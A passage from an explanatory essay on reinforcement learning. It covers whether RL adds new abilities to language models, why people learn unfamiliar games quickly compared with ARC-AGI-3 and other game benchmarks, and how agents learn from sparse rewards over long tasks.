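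Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts in the study's main pass@k test on AIME, would have about a 64 percent chance of including the correct answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems and judged most of it valid, and the programming results are harder to get by luck. But the answer they showcase, about the 900 residents, contains two mistakes. The model writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where it is 905. It reaches the correct answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel, so a strict marker would count it as lucky.

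### Getting the gain without the training

If RL only favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability, the same improvement should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, for instance 4, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Nobody can list all the possible answers, so the method starts with a draft, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. It then repeats the process.

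This involves a kind of lookahead. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 percent, and another leads to two answers with 25 percent each. Token by token, the second opening is more likely, at 50 percent. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power of 2 gives 0.16 for the first opening and 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 for the second, so the first becomes more likely.

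Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched GRPO on a standard mathematics test and sometimes beat it on other kinds of task. They tested it on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. Another version, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

The result did not hold when Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of sampling on harder problems with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On the standard test, MATH-500, sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while RL raised it to 84.4. On the 2024 AIME, sampling scored 9.6 percent and RL scored 23.1. Part of the trouble was that more of the long answers hit the length limit or started repeating themselves. So, at least for this model, RL does more than make likely answers more likely.

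Zhang and colleagues had the base model generate text and compared its top choice for each token with the RL model's. They used the RL model's choice where the two differed, which was at about 4 percent of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0 percent, the RL model 19.3 percent and the mixture 18.4 percent. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, was alone enough to raise its score to 13.2 percent.

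Zhang and colleagues also cite Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills the base model already has. The mixture experiment fits this finding, because the base model could write 96 percent of a good answer once something else had chosen the turning points. But the other 4 percent is still about 250 tokens in an average answer. A chess player who could ask a grandmaster about one move in 25 would also play much better without having the grandmaster's skill. Knowing when to check a calculation or give up on an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics, and probably of running a company.

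### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. It found that much longer RL training could extend what a model can solve, particularly on kinds of task the base model was bad at. Two studies from 2026 help explain how both results could be right.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already within a trillionth of a percentage point of 100 percent. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the model's answers to the approaches it already prefers. Most training in standard RLVR is on such problems. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the data, the last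 15 raised average pass@1 on two tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from those problems. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from its usual mistakes and towards other answers.

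This is decent evidence that RL can add ability, but the gains are small. Their best method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three problems out of 30. On the two larger difficult tests, it only equalled the base model or beat it by 0.2 points. Also, 256 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 times in 77 percent of cases.

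Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on a set of olympiad problems from 68.8 to 66.4 percent, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9. When they continued with the hard problems for four times as long, the model kept solving more of the problems the base model couldn't solve, but it forgot easier ones and its overall score fell. They suggest that this is why ProRL reported gains on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget, while Yue and colleagues found losses in mathematics, where it has a lot. The explanation is plausible, but they tested it on mathematics and a toy task of recognising handwritten digits, not on ProRL's tasks.

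Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning rose from near zero early in RL to clearly positive by the end, and takes them as a sign of new reasoning behaviour. Both conclusions could be true, since arithmetic errors are only one of the things a model represents.

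### From small models to current ones

The experiments described here on whether RL adds ability all used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, where a size is given, and the models were mostly from the Qwen family. Most of the experiments trained on a few thousand mathematics problems with one answer each. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and learn from long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues said that larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment might change their result. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test on the leading closed models, because they would need the version from before RL.

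Some of the findings should still hold for models of any size. Pass@k is calculated the same way, and GRPO still can't learn from a group in which all eight attempts fail. The claim that RL can't take a model beyond its base is much less safe to generalise, because Chen and colleagues found exceptions in a 7-billion-parameter model. That claim is nearly impossible to test on the mathematical proofs that language models produced in 2026, since nobody is going to run a base model a billion times to see whether it would have found one by itself.

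The distinction also matters less on long tasks than on exams. Suppose a project has twenty steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one project in a million, and 256 attempts would hardly help. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model will finish 36 percent of projects. It can now do something it practically couldn't do before, even though it has learned nothing new about any single step. I think this is the best reply to Yue and colleagues, and it makes "only reliability" a poor description of what RL adds.

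The reply assumes that somebody can reward the right steps. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a founder has picked the right first customer. Developers have started to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* includes training with them. A rubric can cover whether a business plan names its competitors and adds up its costs, but it is harder to write a criterion for whether anyone will want the product.

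## Whether people learn faster because of their method or their prior knowledge

RL can improve a language model because pretraining has made some of its guesses good. People also bring prior knowledge to a new task. When an adult learns a video game in ten minutes and a program needs weeks of play, the adult may have a better learning method, or she may just have had less to learn.

We can't tell from speed alone whether someone learns quickly because of their method or their prior knowledge. Suppose a game has one hidden rule, and players run tests to eliminate possible rules. One player thinks 1,024 rules are possible and needs ten tests, because she chooses each test to eliminate half of the remaining rules. Her brother knows from similar games that only 11 rules are plausible, but he checks them one at a time, so he may also need ten tests. His prior knowledge makes up for his less efficient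 method. A player with both advantages would need at most four tests.

If people learn faster because of their method, engineers may need something like the undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes describes. If people learn faster because of their prior knowledge, a machine might catch up by getting similar knowledge in some other way, such as by reading.

### Frostbite, and a game without familiar pictures

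In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, with each new floe adding a block. The player has to finish the igloo and get inside before freezing, while avoiding dangerous animals and picking up fish. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues used the game as a test case in their 2017 paper, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. After its usual training of more than 900 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester with two hours of practice. A later variant of DQN eventually beat the professional, but it had reached only 8 percent of the professional's score after 100 hours and 44 percent after 200.

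Ullman and his co-author Joshua Tenenbaum also tried Frostbite. They each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. DQN had no way to use a video. The game stayed hard for later agents too. EfficientZero, which matched people on the median Atari game after two hours of play, scored about 300 on Frostbite, compared with the professional's 4,335.

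Lake and colleagues argue that people approach new tasks with knowledge they have had since early childhood. Infants expect objects to keep existing when out of sight and other agents to have goals. A new Frostbite player therefore sees floes to stand on and a bear to avoid, whereas DQN started with only coloured pixels.

But Lake and colleagues thought knowledge was only part of the explanation, and that people also learn by building causal models they can reuse. Someone who has learned Frostbite can, if asked, try to die as quickly as possible or touch every floe exactly once. DQN would have to train again for each new goal, because it has learned only which actions raise the usual score.

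In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a game. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, which people finished in about two minutes. Then they changed the graphics but kept the rules the same. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the ladder and the key, and in others the background looked just like the objects. People needed more than 20 minutes when enough of the familiar appearance was gone. Recognising a key as a key helped less than more general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

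A tenfold slowdown accounts for only part of the gap. In the ordinary version of the game, people needed about 3,000 actions and an RL agent needed about four million. Even if people took ten times as many actions, they would need less than a hundredth of the agent's total. The rest of the gap could come from a better method, or from knowledge that changing the pictures can't remove. Players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that a game has a goal.

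### Knowledge built in, and knowledge learned slowly

If prior knowledge explains why people learn quickly, a program that starts with the same knowledge should learn about as fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes such a program, called EMPA. It starts with the knowledge that a game contains kinds of objects, that some of them chase or flee, and that contact between two kinds has a regular effect. If an orange square vanishes when EMPA touches it, EMPA raises the probability of every rule that predicts this and lowers the probability of the others. It explores by seeking out contacts with uncertain effects, and it plans by simulating the game under its current best theory. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned in minutes, about as efficiently as people.

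EMPA is good evidence that an agent can learn games quickly using known methods, since it consists of Bayesian inference, simulation and search. However, Tsividis and colleagues gave it the vocabulary in which the games were written, so the correct theory of each game was always among those it could consider, whereas nobody can give a company's founder a list of the rules that customers might follow.

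In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (2019), Matthew Botvinick, Sam Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind suggested that prior knowledge could come from earlier, slow learning, which they argue produces fast learning.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. After a few choices, he replaced both objects and began again. At first the monkeys learned each new pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they had learned how this kind of problem works and needed only one try. If the first object they chose had food under it, they stayed with it, and if not, they switched.

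A neural network can do the same. Engineers train a recurrent network, one that carries information forward from step to step, on many related tasks. RL slowly changes its weights across all of them. They then freeze the weights and give the network a new task. It adapts within a few attempts because its internal activity tracks what has happened so far and its weights determine how to respond.

This makes the choice between method and knowledge less clear-cut, because the monkeys' rule of staying with an object after a success is a learning method that they acquired from experience. Botvinick and colleagues also point out that strong assumptions speed up learning only when they fit the task. If Harlow had begun moving the food to the other object after every choice, his experienced monkeys would have done worse than beginners.

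Language models fit the same description. Pretraining and RL are the slow part, and in-context learning, which is learning within the current input, is the fast part. If Botvinick and colleagues are right, a language model with frozen weights should be able to learn an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person. Researchers tested this in 2026.

### New games in a brain scanner

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 adults who learned games inside a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels. The games came from the family that EMPA was built for, and everything on the screen was a coloured square with no hint of what it did. Players had to find out which squares killed them, which they could push and what counted as winning. Later levels added new rules.

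Botos and colleagues gave the games to eight language models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families, to EMPA, and to two deep RL agents that learned each game from scratch. The RL agents were EfficientZero V2, which has a learned world model, and Double DQN, which is model-free. The language models received the positions and colours of the squares as text. They could reread their own earlier reasoning, but their weights never changed.

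Botos and colleagues mainly measured how many steps a player took before first winning a level. They compared each system's distribution of these numbers with the human distribution on a logarithmic scale, where a distance of zero means the two are identical. They also counted the steps in later wins on the same level, which show how well the player uses what it has found out.

| | Distance from human learning times | Median steps in a repeat win | Levels solved |
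|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | 75% |
| Language models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 40 | – |

The language models learned at nearly the human rate, while both deep RL agents needed orders of magnitude more experience. EfficientZero V2 did no better on this measure than the agent without a world model, so a world model isn't enough if the agent has to learn it from scratch. EMPA solved almost as many levels as the best language model, DeepSeek V3.2, while the smallest Qwen model solved hardly any.

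The percentages of solved levels aren't strictly comparable. People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, but a program had to win twice in a row to reach the next level, so one that got stuck early also missed all the later levels. The language models also had help from instructions that included a general description of how grid games work and advice on discovering rules.

After winning a level once, people took a shorter route the next time, but some language models replayed their first winning route move for move, even when they had described a better one in their reasoning. For example, a model that had gone to a locked door before fetching the key might make the same pointless trip again. This repetition was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, which suggests a weakness of particular models rather than of in-context learning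 in general.

Botos and colleagues fed the models the same game positions that the people had seen, and used the models' internal activity to predict the people's recorded brain activity. Predictions from the language models were about ten times as accurate as those from the RL agents. In visual areas, the best language models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best RL agent stayed below 0.015. A language model with random weights predicted brain activity about as poorly as the RL agents, so the language models' advantage came from training.

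But this doesn't show that the brain and the models learn in the same way. The predictions hardly changed when Botos and colleagues removed 90 percent of the game's history from the model's input, and a model can't use what it learned from history it no longer has. The model that predicted brain activity best, Qwen3.5-35B, wasn't the best player. Botos and colleagues conclude that people and models match in how they represent the current position, and they say their method doesn't capture learning or planning.

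They attribute most of the gap between language models and deep RL to the prior knowledge each brings to a new game. They also acknowledge that they can't control for the models' training data. Several of the games involve keys, doors and pursuers, and there is a lot of writing about such games on the internet.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that tries to remove this advantage. The foundation wrote 135 puzzle games for it. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

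The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that the games differed by asking whether one short program could solve two of them. They also ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure a player couldn't get past the opening level by luck.

The ARC-AGI-3 games do rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge: objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. These are close to the assumptions that helped Dubey's players most. So people playing ARC-AGI-3 can't use what they know about keys and ladders, but they can still use their more useful prior knowledge.

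Nearly 500 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. But people finished only 145 of the 342 attempts, or 42 percent, in the results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The private games, which the foundation uses to test models, are harder.

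The score rewards players for using few actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level's score is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115 percent. A model that takes as many actions as the baseline gets 100 percent, and one that takes twice as many gets 25 percent. The test cuts a model off at five times the baseline, so a level earns either at least 4 percent or nothing. Later levels count for more, and a model can't make up for an unfinished level by being quick on the others. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes for free.

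The baseline originally came from the second-best player on each level, so one lucky early choice could set a standard that no amount of reasoning would reach. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who finished the level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. On a hard level, the people who finish are a capable minority. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so a perfect score is well above what an ordinary person gets.

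### From under 1 percent to 100

In spring 2026, the leading models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest model score at the test's release, 0.50 percent. Newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. The test then seemed to strongly support the view that people have a better method, since people and models both had core knowledge but only people could use it.

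Part of the problem was the software that connected the models to the games. In July, OpenAI reported that the standard set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

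A much better model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on private games in the standard set-up, where only the notes it wrote were carried forward. It scored 99.9 percent when the software kept its reasoning between moves.

Others soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November. These high scores depend on the set-up, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who gives much lower figures for the standard one:

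| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which many reports compared, come from different set-ups. On the same set-up, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, which is still a very large improvement.

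ARC Prize thinks that a truly general system should succeed in the standard set-up. But the set-up that keeps the model's working state seems fairer for comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard set-up is more like testing someone who forgets everything between moves except what she has written down. Memory also mattered more than long deliberation. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent when the software kept its working state, 34 points more than it scored at the highest reasoning setting in the standard set-up.

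In a run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who finished, and about half as many per level on average. Once a model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better, though ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It used a shorthand it made up for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and which changes to make in which order. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a small simulator and a planner for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen.

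This is very similar to EMPA's method of proposing a theory, testing it and planning with it. Tsividis and colleagues had to build that method and its vocabulary by hand, while Astra wrote its own theories as it played. If the human advantage in 2021 lay in learning by building causal models, a language model can now do that too, and this didn't require discovering a new learning algorithm.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that supports the same point. Its agents, built on an open Qwen model, try short series of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can reread. The system scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games, running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The winner of a preview contest in summer 2025, which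 used a network trained with RL to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. However, Frieder designed his system for this test, so some of its skill at exploring comes from him.

The ability is also far from universal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 3 and 6 percent in autumn 2026, although its predecessor, V4-Flash, had solved 59 percent of the levels in *Reason to Play*. The two tests gave models different instructions and kept different amounts of their reasoning, which may explain much of the gap. But the games in *Reason to Play* were also more like existing video games, so a model that relies on knowledge of similar games would do better on them.

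### The experience that a score leaves out

These results refute the claim that only people can learn an unfamiliar game in a few hundred moves. They also make it much harder to argue that people's fast learning is evidence of an undiscovered algorithm in the brain, because language models with frozen weights now learn these games in fewer moves than people do.

ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from a game's first move. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would reach about 220 million words by the age of 20, and language models train on thousands of times as many. If those words count as experience, people still learn from much less of it. But people also spend those years seeing and touching things, and they inherit the results of evolution. Nobody knows how to convert natural selection into a number of words, so neither side can calculate the total experience behind human learning.

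The remaining dispute is mostly about what Botvinick calls the slow part of learning. Astra and people both start a new game well prepared. People may still have a better method for becoming well prepared from little data, but no result on ARC-AGI-3 bears on that, because the test begins after the preparation is over. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch without internet text, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static puzzles. Frieder's system scored 87.22 percent there using a pretrained language model more than 2,000 times as large.

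It is also unclear how closely Astra's preparation matched the test. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. It reports that on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. If OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of invented puzzle games, Astra would resemble Harlow's monkeys after hundreds of pairs. It would still be learning each new game quickly, but that would be weaker evidence of how it would cope with a different kind of problem.

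People also remain much cheaper, even though Astra is more efficient in moves. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. Thinking more to save actions makes sense when actions are expensive, as they are in business.

The games are also easier than running a company because they are deterministic. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, so one careful test can establish a rule. Suppose a founder wants to know whether a new sales pitch succeeds 60 percent of the time, when the old one succeeded 50 percent. By the usual statistical standards, she needs to give the new pitch about 190 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and by then her customers or competitors may have changed. Neither a person nor a model can avoid needing this many trials by reasoning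 well about the pitches already made. Prior knowledge helps more here than in a puzzle game, because she can use it to judge which pitches are worth trying.

ARC-AGI-3 is also closed-ended. Each game has a goal, which the player has to discover, and the game signals when the player has reached it. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas.

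## Learning from rare rewards over long tasks

A founder comparing two sales pitches hears a yes or no at the end of each meeting, but much of her other work produces no clear result for months. If she picks a market and the company runs out of money two years later, she has one result and hundreds of decisions that might explain it.

People often call this the problem of sparse rewards over long horizons. It involves three separate difficulties, and a method can solve one without helping with the others. A learner has to come across a reward before it can learn anything from one. It then has to work out which of its actions led to the reward. It also has to consider consequences far in the future when choosing what to do now.

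### Finding a first reward

Imagine a lock that opens after ten correct choices in a row, with four buttons for each choice. A learner that presses buttons at random has a one in $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, chance of opening it on each try, so it needs about a million tries on average. Even after a million tries, there is a 39 percent chance that it has never opened the lock.

Now suppose the lock clicks after the fifth correct choice, and the learner treats the click as a reward. It needs $4^5$ = 1,024 tries on average to hear the click and another 1,024 to find the other five choices, so the total falls to about two thousand.

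This calculation assumes that the learner can reach the click reliably once it has learned how. If it succeeded only one time in ten, the second half would take about 10,000 tries. The click also has to follow correct choices. A click after five wrong choices would be just as easy to find, but it would teach the learner to start with a sequence that can't open the lock.

For years, the standard example of this difficulty was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, and a single mistake can be fatal. MuZero scored zero. Agents did better when they could start from positions saved during human play, which left fewer steps before the next reward. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI beat the average human score without using human play, by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens.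 Their method, random network distillation, uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into numbers, and trains a second network to predict those numbers. The second network's error is larger on screens that have rarely appeared in its training, so the error can serve as the bonus.

Novelty is a good guide in Montezuma's Revenge because reaching a new room usually means making progress, but it can be a bad guide elsewhere. In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three novelty bonuses on two simulated robot tasks where the only reward came at the end. Two of the bonuses helped a lot when the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. All three did worse than having no bonus when it had to insert a peg into a hole, a task with many novel ways to fail.

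Language models mostly avoid the problem because pretraining makes some of their first attempts good enough to earn a reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that when a model hardly ever succeeds at a type of task, developers first train it on more examples of the behaviour they want. The essay calls exploration "strikingly far from solved", because the current plan is either to cover every valuable task with human data or to hope that models learn to explore from human examples.

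### Waiting for the outcome or trusting a critic

Once a learner has found a reward, it can wait until each episode ends and give out credit according to the result. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, plays complete episodes and then works backwards from the last step, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out. For each step it computes the return, which is the discounted reward that followed:

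$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Training then makes actions with high returns more likely. GRPO also waits for the outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Network Control with Application-Driven Objectives* (2025) notes that the estimates REINFORCE uses are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average. But they have high variance, meaning they differ a lot from one episode to the next. Suppose luck adds or subtracts one point at each of 100 steps. The total then typically varies by about 10 points, so the learner has to average about 100 episodes to estimate an action's value to within a point. For a task of 10,000 steps, it would need about 10,000 episodes.

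A learner with a critic can bootstrap, which means using the critic's estimate in place of the actual rewards after the next step. Only one step's luck then affects each estimate, so in this example one episode is as informative as 100 were before. But if the critic overrates the next state by three points, the estimate will also be three points too high. This error, called bias, shrinks only if the critic improves, however many episodes the learner plays.

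*ACSAC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that bias can also build up over a long task. A critic that learns one step at a time trains each estimate on its own estimate for the next step, so small errors compound. The learner can instead add up several steps of real reward before using the critic's estimate, but this causes a different problem when it learns from old recordings. If a good first move was followed by four blunders from an earlier version of the agent, the learner will rate the first move too low because of the blunders.

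Action chunking avoids this by having the critic score a short sequence of actions as a unit. The score then accounts for any blunders in the sequence, and information about a reward travels back several steps at a time. But the agent can't react to anything new until the sequence ends. In ACSAC, the critic scores sequences of every length up to a maximum, usually five steps, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. One simulated arm picking up a cube committed to five steps when approaching it, one when lining up its gripper, and two when grasping.

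Chen and colleagues tested this on 25 manipulation tasks and 15 navigation tasks, all with sparse rewards. Every agent learned first from recorded behaviour and then from a million steps of its own:

| Method | Manipulation | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| BFN, single steps | 63% | 57% |
| FQL, single steps | 58% | 68% |
| QC, fixed chunks | 86% | 75% |
| QC-FQL, fixed chunks | 86% | 49% |
| ACSAC, chunks of varying length | 94% | 91% |

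Fixed-length action chunks helped with manipulation, but QC-FQL did much worse at navigation than FQL, its single-step counterpart. Varying the chunk length removed most of that gap, though raising the maximum from five steps to seven lowered success on one set of cube tasks. Five steps of a robot arm are also far shorter than a task like carrying out a business plan over a quarter.

### Using the critic's estimates as rewards

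A critic's estimates can also fill the silence between rewards. In potential-based reward shaping, an idea from 1999, the agent receives an extra reward whenever it moves to a state with a higher potential, $\Phi$:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, an agent that moves from a state with a potential of 0.2 to one with 0.5 gets an extra reward of 0.3. It loses the same 0.3 if it goes back, so it can't gain extra reward by moving in a loop. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. A fixed potential therefore doesn't change which behaviour is best, only how soon the agent gets a hint about it.

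SLOPE uses the critic's estimates as the potential. A critic trained on a thousand failures and one success tends to rate everything near zero, so the method penalises underestimates slightly more than overestimates. It then trains the agent's reward model on the shaped rewards, which gives the planner a signal to follow when the real reward is beyond its horizon.

Li and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm, with about an hour of training per task and 20 test attempts. Their agent succeeded in 65 percent of attempts at both pushing and grasping a cube. MoDem, a similar agent without the shaping, succeeded in 15 percent of pushes and 35 percent of grasps. SAC, a standard actor-critic without a world model, never succeeded at either.

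However, SLOPE starts from demonstrations, and people stepped in to correct the robot during training. Before the first success, a critic has no reward to propagate, so its potential is flat. TD-MPC2, the planning agent that SLOPE builds on, had no demonstrations and failed on all the simulated tasks with sparse rewards. These results show that a critic can make much better use of a reward that somebody has already found.

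### How much a pass or a fail can teach

No method of assigning credit can get more information out of a reward than the reward contains. If an episode ends in a pass with probability $p$ and a fail otherwise, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Success rate | Information per episode |
|---|---|
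| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits |

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, almost every episode ends in the failure the learner expected, so it takes nearly 90 episodes to get one bit of information. At the same success rate, a pass at the end of a two-year project carries no more information than a pass at the end of a two-minute task.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this argument to language models. When a model learns to predict text, every token teaches it something, whereas RL gives it about one bit per answer, or roughly a thousand times less per token if answers run to thousands of tokens. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the model could absorb at most 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines predicted that such training would need very little capacity. It froze the weights of an 8-billion-parameter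 model and trained only a small add-on with 3 million parameters, which worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, from its 5.3 million episodes of RL.

This makes the success of RL on language models surprising. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that ten updates can be enough for a clear gain. Its explanation is that predicting text provides many bits of information, most of them irrelevant to finishing the task, while RL provides only a few bits but all of them are relevant. On this account, a few bits are enough for a model that is already close to the right behaviour, but far too few for learning a language from scratch.

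The explanation is speculative, as stated in the essay, but it fits the earlier evidence that RL mostly teaches small models when to use skills they already have. It also suggests that RL on rewards alone should fail on tasks where the learner is far from competent and each attempt takes a lot of time or compute.

The limit applies only to what an agent learns from the reward. An agent with a world model also learns from what it observes along the way. For example, if a founder's company sells to hospitals and fails, the failure gives her one bit of information, but she has also learned how long hospitals take to sign a contract.

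### Options, and why good ones are hard to find

Planning far ahead gets easier if the agent can choose among large actions, such as the options in Sutton's OaK proposal. An option consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and the set of states in which the agent may start it. For example, "drive to the airport" can start anywhere with a car and a road, consists of thousands of small movements, and stops at the terminal. If each option lasts 30 steps, a task of 3,000 steps takes 100 decisions. This shrinks the search for a first reward, and credit for a reward has to pass back through fewer decisions.

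Executing a known option is ordinary RL, with a reward for reaching the stopping point. Choosing which options to have is much harder. In a building with ten rooms and four actions in each, there are $4^{10}$ fixed ways of behaving, $2^{10}$ sets of rooms in which to stop, and $2^{10}$ sets in which to start. That makes about a trillion options, nearly all of them pointless. Which ones are useful depends on tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. A bad option is worse than none, because it carries the agent past the place where it should have turned.

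Training the options along with everything else hasn't solved this. A learner can drift toward options that stop after one step, which are just actions, or options that never stop, which are just policies, and either way it loses the benefit of using options. LeCun's group avoided this problem in H-JEPA by fixing how far ahead each level predicts.

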